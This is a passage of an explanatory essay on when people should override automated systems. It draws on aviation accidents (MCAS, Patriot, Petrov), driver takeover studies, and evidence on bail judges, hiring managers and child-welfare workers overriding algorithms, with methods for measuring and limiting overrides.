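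The pilots of Lion Air 610 had several minutes to respond. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report, the first long nose-down command came about nine minutes before the final dive. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer took more than a minute to find it. He then read through it while answering the controller's repeated instructions to change direction. The checklist addressed a real problem, but following it could not stop the nose-down trim.

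Meanwhile, the captain kept countering MCAS, usually with several seconds of nose-up trim. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. In the next 48 seconds, MCAS applied about 23 seconds of nose-down trim and the first officer applied about 10 seconds of nose-up trim. He was soon pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

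The captain on the previous day's flight noticed the trim moving by itself and turned it off with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed. He had tested whether the automatic trim was the cause without knowing that MCAS existed. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew, an advantage the crew of Lion Air 610 did not have.

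The Ethiopian crew also used the cutout switches, but by then MCAS had trimmed the nose too far down, and the switches left them no workable way to correct it. The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, and the first officer reported that the manual trim wheel was not working. At high speed, the force of the air on the tail makes that wheel very hard to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the crew briefly used the electric trim again, so they had probably switched its power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

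Boeing had assumed that crews would quickly recognise unwanted trim movements and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses reproduced the trim movement but not the other warnings that a faulty sensor would cause, so the pilots in the simulator faced a much easier problem than the accident crews did. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Indonesian investigators judged the assumptions consistent with industry guidelines, but incorrect.

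### When to disconnect

The formula for deciding when to treat a possible clot also applies to switching off a system that may be faulty. MCAS was rarely needed, so disconnecting it by mistake would usually have meant little more than trimming by hand for the rest of the flight. Leaving it on with a faulty sensor could destroy the aircraft. If that outcome was 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken disconnection, pilots should have disconnected MCAS whenever the chance of a fault was above 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000), or about 0.1%. Rejecting a TCAS advisory needs a much higher threshold, because rejecting a good one can cause a collision.

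The rule also needs a sign that people can recognise under stress without diagnosing the cause. Boeing expected crews to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway. But MCAS stopped whenever pilots used their trim switches and restarted later, so it did not look like a typical runaway. "If the trim repeatedly moves against you" would have been a better trigger than "if the trim runs continuously" or "if MCAS fails".

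Finally, people must have enough time to notice the sign, carry out the procedure and recover. The order of the steps may also matter. The Ethiopian crew would have been in a better position if they had brought the nose fully back to neutral with the electric trim before switching it off.

### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports are good evidence of how accidents happen. The Überlingen recordings show how two reasonable instructions caused a collision, and the Lion Air data show how a series of warnings and tasks kept a crew from dealing with the most dangerous problem.

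But these accidents can't show how often overriding a system helps. People died at Überlingen after a crew rejected an automated instruction, and on Lion Air 610 after a crew failed to disconnect an automated system. We can't tell which mistake is more common by counting such accidents, because investigators seldom write long reports about flights on which pilots followed a good instruction and landed safely. The radar study is more useful for this because it includes advisories that did not lead to an accident.

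Successful overrides can go unrecorded too. After the flight on 28 October, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments to an engineer, but the aircraft's log did not mention that the column had shaken or that the crew had used the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked. Few people would have heard of that override if the aircraft had not crashed the next day.

### Judging an alarm by its base rate

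Sometimes an alarm calls for an action that is itself dangerous, such as firing a missile. The operator then has to consider how common real threats are compared with false alarms.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A Patriot radar later targeted an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

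The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks during the main fighting, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. A system that detected all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 5,000 for a missile would raise about eight false alarms and nine real ones. Nearly half of its alarms would be false, even though it classified 99.98% of coalition flights correctly.

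How far to trust an alarm also depends on the type of threat it reports. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, but the known threat from anti-radiation missiles was low. The British inquiry criticised the system's settings for covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not easily check the alarm against a wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system might well have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

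Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had slightly more time when a satellite warning system reported an American missile launch on 26 September 1983. It soon reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

Petrov later said that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. To see how much the first reason could matter, suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000 and of a false alarm 1 in 1,000. After an alarm, the odds of an attack would be 1 to 10. If half of false alarms but only 1% of real attacks showed up as five missiles, the odds would fall to 1 to 500.

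The four later launch warnings added little support for the first, because they came from the same satellite system and could share its error. Ground radar, an independent source, detected nothing, but it could not have seen missiles until several minutes after launch. Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he said he had been far from certain. His decision is a good example of how to reason about an alarm, but one correct guess does not show that officers should generally disregard alarms.

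### Taking over from a partly automated car

Drivers of partly automated cars are supposed to watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed, but people find this kind of monitoring hard to keep up.

In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how quickly people took back control from automated driving. The average was about 2.7 seconds, and drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a car travels about 80 metres in that time. Eriksson and Stanton found in 2017 that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds when there was no emergency. In an earlier simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, so drivers have only begun to regain control when they touch the wheel or the brake.

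Drivers in these experiments were usually told when to take over. Before a real crash, the car may give no useful warning. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. US investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly misclassified her and did not sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before. The operator had been looking away from the road until about one second before the collision. An attentive operator might have had time to brake, but nobody could have responded to the alert in time.

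More time to react doesn't help drivers who aren't looking, either. When the US road-safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it had detailed data on 109 crashes in which the front of the car hit something. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The sample contains only crashes, so it doesn't show how often drivers intervened successfully.

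Some cars with more automation let drivers look away until the car signals them to take over. If the driver does not respond, United Nations rules generally require the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the signal before it starts to bring itself to a stop. This protection works only if the car detects that it needs the driver, which the Uber car did not do in time.

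## Measuring overrides and limiting them

To find out whether overrides help, a hospital has to record ordinary cases, because it can't rely on doctors' memories or reports of serious accidents.

### What to record

For each patient, the record should contain the doctor's answer before she saw the system's, the system's answer and version number, the final decision, her reason for any override, and the eventual diagnosis.

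The doctor's first answer matters because it shows when she disagreed with the system but gave way. She disagreed with it about 100 patients and was right about 20. Suppose she overrode it for 30 and was right about 12. She gave way on the other 70, although she was right about 8. Her override success rate of 40% is twice what she would have achieved by choosing which disagreements to override at random, so she has some ability to tell when the system is wrong. But 18 of her 30 overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so she would have made fewer mistakes by never overriding.

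Her reasons for overriding the system might show how she could improve. Perhaps she knew a fact missing from the system's inputs in 10 of the overrides and was right in 8 of those. In the other 20 she only read the scan differently, and she was right in 4. She should then keep overriding the system when she knows such a fact and stop when she only reads the scan differently. Ten overrides are too few to be sure of this, though, because guessing by coin toss would get at least 8 out of 10 right about 5% of the time.

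### How many overrides it takes

Let *d* be the gap between a doctor's true override success rate and 50%, the break-even rate for yes-or-no decisions when both kinds of error are equally harmful. Then

overrides needed ≈ 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 0.25 is the variance of a single result when right and wrong are equally likely. The 1.96 sets the significance level, the risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the hospital's chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%.

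Telling a true rate of 55% from 50% therefore takes about 780 overrides. A rate of 60% takes about 200, and 65% takes about 90. If the doctor makes 30 overrides a year, the hospital would need three years to recognise a rate of 65%. It would need 26 years to recognise a rate of 55%, and would have replaced the system several times by then. But 30 such doctors make 900 overrides a year, so the hospital can judge its overrides as a whole within a year.

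Rankings of individual doctors are much less reliable. If 60 doctors each made 30 overrides and all had a true success rate of 50%, about three of them would get at least 20 right by luck, and a hospital that looked only at the top of the ranking would mistake them for experts.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The record may also lack some outcomes, and the decisions themselves often determine which ones. If a patient goes home without treatment and dies elsewhere, the hospital may count "no clot" as correct. Researchers call this the problem of selective outcomes, or selective labels.

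Bail is the standard example. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 of them and jails 20. Of the 80, 10 (12.5%) miss court or commit a crime. If none of the 20 would have done so, releasing all 100 would have given a rate of 10%, and the judge did worse than the algorithm. If all 20 would have, the rate would have been 30%, and the judge did much better. Assuming that the 20 would have behaved like the 80 doesn't help, because that assumes the judge had no skill at choosing whom to jail, which is what the comparison is meant to measure.

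Missing outcomes also distort what people learn from their own overrides. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan built a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine, such as a doctor deciding whether to perform the biopsies it recommends. According to ESMT Berlin, the business school where both work, the doctor in the model trusts the machine more when its advice proves correct but learns nothing when she skips the biopsy. Chen, Hu and Li (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* that she never sets out to test the machine, so she may never find out whether it is better than she is.

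A doctor can get stuck in this way even if she doesn't dislike machines. Suppose she performs a biopsy only if the chance of cancer is above 10%, and she believes that 5% of the patients the machine flags have cancer, when the true figure is 20%. She will override every flag, so she will never see a biopsy result that could correct her belief. If she followed the machine on 20 of these patients, chosen at random, she should find about four cancers. If the true figure were 5%, she would find four or more less than 2% of the time. When the machine has the better record, this test has little downside, because she should be following the machine by default anyway.

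### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) estimates the missing outcomes for bail judges, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

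The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases very few people may see little misconduct for that reason alone. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or faced a new arrest. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate, however many the judge releases, so any difference must come from ranking them differently.

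Some of the low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. But judges were assigned almost at random among people arrested at the same time, so they all saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their results show how the whole group would behave. For each cut-off, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the share of defendants that judge released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Without this step, anywhere from none to 98% of the judges could have been worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumed about the people in jail.

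In the 2023 working-paper version, Angelova and colleagues estimate that the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The judges released 830 of every 1,000 defendants, so this amounts to about 20 extra cases of misconduct. About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. The rest did worse than it, and nearly 70% of all the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that share is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

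The researchers also estimate that if the judges had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people they did release. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and weighed its inputs similarly. To find out what set them apart, the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from those inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the decisions the model predicted for them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the information judges had beyond the algorithm's inputs helped the better ones and misled the rest.

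For example, the weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They also overreacted to other people's crimes. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such a case. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

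These estimates assume that the judges were trying to minimise misconduct, as the law required, and that the extended lines are accurate. Several other methods of filling in the missing outcomes gave similar results. The judges also had little chance to gather private information, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A doctor who can examine a patient and ask questions might do better.

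### A randomised trial of a bail tool

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests in which a judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the person without a deposit. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores risk from a person's age and criminal history. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with the tool about 6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

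Random assignment let the researchers measure this change without knowing how people who got cash bail would otherwise have behaved. Suppose each half of the trial had 1,000 people, of whom the same unknown number, *N*, would commit no crime if released without bail. The judge releases 600 of these *N* people without bail when working without the tool, and 620 when using it. The number given needless bail then falls from *N* − 600 to *N* − 620, which is 20 fewer people whatever *N* is.

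The tool never made decisions alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even at the favourable end of that range, it would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge. There was no clear difference between the two in the number of people wrongly released. The judge's decisions were better if needless bail is at least 1.8 times as harmful as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, the researchers could not tell which was better.

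Much of the conflict with the study of 62 judges may come from how the two studies handled strictness. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations unchanged, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool that recommends bail more often will usually recommend it unnecessarily more often too, even if it ranks people well. A more lenient cut-off might have changed the result. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used interim data, which covered about 40% of the cases in the trial.

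In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI in criminal courts and likewise found mixed results in studies comparing judges with AI tools. Judges often override the tools, but there is little evidence about when this improves their decisions.

### Managers who ignored a job test

Employers also have missing outcomes, because they can't see how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire anyone they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired.

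Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made the most exceptions should have made the best hires. The shorter stays were costly because half of all workers left within about three months, and companies paid for their first weeks of training.

Some of the missing outcomes became available when managers hired people they had passed over in an earlier month. Green applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 12% longer. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also had output per hour for a quarter of the hires and found no sign that exceptions brought in more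 productive people.

The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers. If a green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire would look like an exception. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues used only groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain the result.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

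People did better in a case where the system had a fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a glitch fed wrong values into the calculation, including zeros in place of real counts. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and found that the workers' decisions matched them better than they matched the scores the workers were shown.

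Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The results suggest that they chose well. More than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others, though these figures cover only the calls that workers chose to investigate.

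The hotline workers had heard the calls and could look up the family's records themselves, so the glitch did not corrupt the information they had. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. Most of the doctors and students in the heart-sound experiment failed to recognise a malfunction, but they had no second source to check.

The workers may not have noticed anything wrong. Someone who reads the original records and gives the score only moderate weight will tend to agree with the correct score, because it summarises the same records. Many of the errors were also small. The study is good evidence that independent access to the facts limits the damage from a fault, but it doesn't show that the workers could improve on a working score.

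### Testing for knowledge beyond the system's inputs

Even experts whose overrides do harm overall may have useful information that the system lacks. In 2023, Rohan Alur and colleagues proposed a test for this that compares cases the system can't tell apart. A hospital, for example, would find pairs of patients whose recorded data are the same, or nearly so, and randomly swap a doctor's answers within some of the pairs. If the doctor knows only what is in the data, she can't distinguish the two patients in a pair, so the swapped answers should be right about as often as the real ones.

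When the answers are yes or no, a pair is informative only if one patient had a clot, the other did not, and the doctor gave different answers for them. Suppose there are 40 such pairs. Without extra knowledge, she should name the right patient in about 20. If she is right in 28, she almost certainly knows something that isn't in the data, since luck would produce a result that good less than 1% of the time.

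Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The doctors appeared to use information that a standard risk score did not include, although the score was arguably more accurate than they were. Passing the test is therefore a reason to find out what the expert noticed and add it to the system's inputs, not to let the expert override the system freely.

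A doctor can pass the test without using private information if the paired patients differ slightly in their recorded data and she responds to that difference. With only a few suitable pairs, she could fail the test despite knowing something useful.

### Reasons and second reviewers

If the hospital finds from its records that overrides do more harm than good, it can restrict them without banning them. The mildest restriction is to require a reason, which makes each override slightly more trouble and should discourage casual ones. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the state's bail recommendation. But the law introduced the requirement and the recommendation together, so the requirement's effect can't be isolated from the changes that Albright measured. No experiment seems to have tested the requirement alone. For now, the best argument for requiring reasons is that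 the hospital can compare them with outcomes.

A second reviewer could stop bad overrides, but only if they can recognise them. If doctors propose 100 overrides, of which 40 are right and 60 are wrong, letting them all through causes a net loss of 20 correct answers. A reviewer who approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones lets through 32 right and 24 wrong overrides, a net gain of 8. If the reviewer approves 70% of the wrong ones instead, 42 of them go ahead, and the result is a net loss of 10. With this mix, the reviewer has to approve right overrides at more than one and a half times the rate of wrong ones to produce a net gain. A reviewer who reads the same scan and hears the doctor's argument first may not be that selective.

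There is little field evidence on limiting overrides. In Allegheny County, hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call if the system warned of a very high risk that a child would end up in care. They still dismissed 34% of the calls with this warning, and 43% of those where it appeared only because of a glitch. The requirement evidently left room for useful overrides, but De-Arteaga and colleagues had no comparison group of workers without it, so we don't know whether it prevented harmful ones.

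### Caps on overrides and bounds on the system

A cap on overrides forces people to save them for the cases where they expect the most benefit. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a person should use a limited supply. In its example, a caseworker can override a rule about which homeless households get scarce transitional housing. The caseworker should use an override only if the gain is larger than the expected value of saving that override for later.

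For instance, a caseworker might have two decisions left and one override. An override would gain nothing in half of all decisions and an average of 10 extra weeks of stable housing in the others. Keeping the override for the last decision is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 weeks on average, so the caseworker should use it now only for a gain of more than 5 weeks. It makes sense to use overrides early if the gains are all similar, but to wait if a few cases offer enormous gains.

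In records from St. Louis, caseworkers' overrides were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, as they might be if people had a limited number to use. Staffing and the timing of new cases could also explain the pattern. Pokharel and colleagues did not test whether capping overrides improves outcomes.

Managers who made more exceptions hired worse, which suggests that a cap on overrides might help. However, the bail judges' override rates were not significantly related to how well they did, so the same cap for everyone would restrict the best judges as much as the worst. A cap would also be dangerous during a malfunction, when people may need to override every answer, so overrides for suspected faults should not count towards it.

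People can instead set bounds on the system's output in advance. Chen, Hu and Li describe a petrol station manager whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager has capped the price at $5.00 and charges that. The manager accepts any recommendation below $5.00.

Chen and colleagues show mathematically that such a bound usually adds nothing, and can make decisions worse, once an algorithm has enough data and keeps getting closer to the best decision. They find that a bound can still help when the algorithm ignores something important (such as a competitor's prices), assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from data contaminated by errors. The result is theoretical, but it supports using bounds to protect against faults. For example, a hospital could block any recommended dose above a known safe maximum without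 asking doctors to second-guess ordinary doses.

### Override rights for people with a good record

Because judges vary in skill, another option is to let only people who have beaten the system override it. Skill seems to last long enough for this to work. Angelova and colleagues used the first half of each judge's cases to predict the judge's performance in the second half. Judges they expected to be 1 percentage point worse than the algorithm were about 0.7 points worse on average.

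Picking out the right people is harder, because even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how good any one judge was. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted skill. The only characteristic that clearly mattered was a background in law enforcement, and judges who had one were less likely to be among the better ones.

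Suppose 10 of a hospital group's 100 doctors have a true override success rate of 65% and the other 90 have a rate of 40%. If the group grants override rights to everyone who gets more than half of their first 20 overrides right, about 9 of the 10 will qualify, but so will about 11 of the 90. Most of the doctors with override rights would then be making the system's results worse. If the group waits for 90 overrides and requires at least 55 to be right, about 8 of the 10 and almost none of the 90 will qualify.

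While they wait, doctors can record what they would have done and let the system's answer stand, as long as the hospital still allows exceptions for obvious faults. This builds up evidence without exposing patients to the overrides. Doctors without override rights should keep recording their answers so they can earn them later. Everyone may need to qualify again after a major update to the system.

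No study described here has tried this policy. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching weaker judges to concentrate on the information that better judges use, or adding that information to the algorithm. If the algorithm could use it, the better judges might lose their advantage, but every defendant would benefit from what those judges had noticed.

### Letting the system choose the cases

Under all of these limits, a person still decides when to step in. Alternatively, the system can decide most cases alone and refer the rest to people. Chen and colleagues describe one version of this, called learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018. Developers train the system to account for the expert's accuracy as well as its own, so it refers the cases where the expert is likely to do better. These may not be the cases where the system's own predictions are least certain.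 For example, referring a blurred scan doesn't help if the doctor can't read it either.

This approach has some direct support. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which dividing cases between a machine and people gave more accurate results than either alone. The possible gain depends on how much the strengths of the people and the machine differ. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to look for the best rule for when to show the judge the tool's recommendation. The rule they found showed it only when a person's risk scores were high, and it reduced the share of wrong decisions by just 1 percentage point.

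Referral won't catch the system's confident mistakes, so the hospital should also have doctors judge a random sample of the unreferred cases without seeing the system's answers. If the system decides 9,000 cases a year on its own, a 2% sample contains 180. At an error rate of 1%, the system would be wrong on about two of them, or about 18 if a fault raised the rate to 10%.
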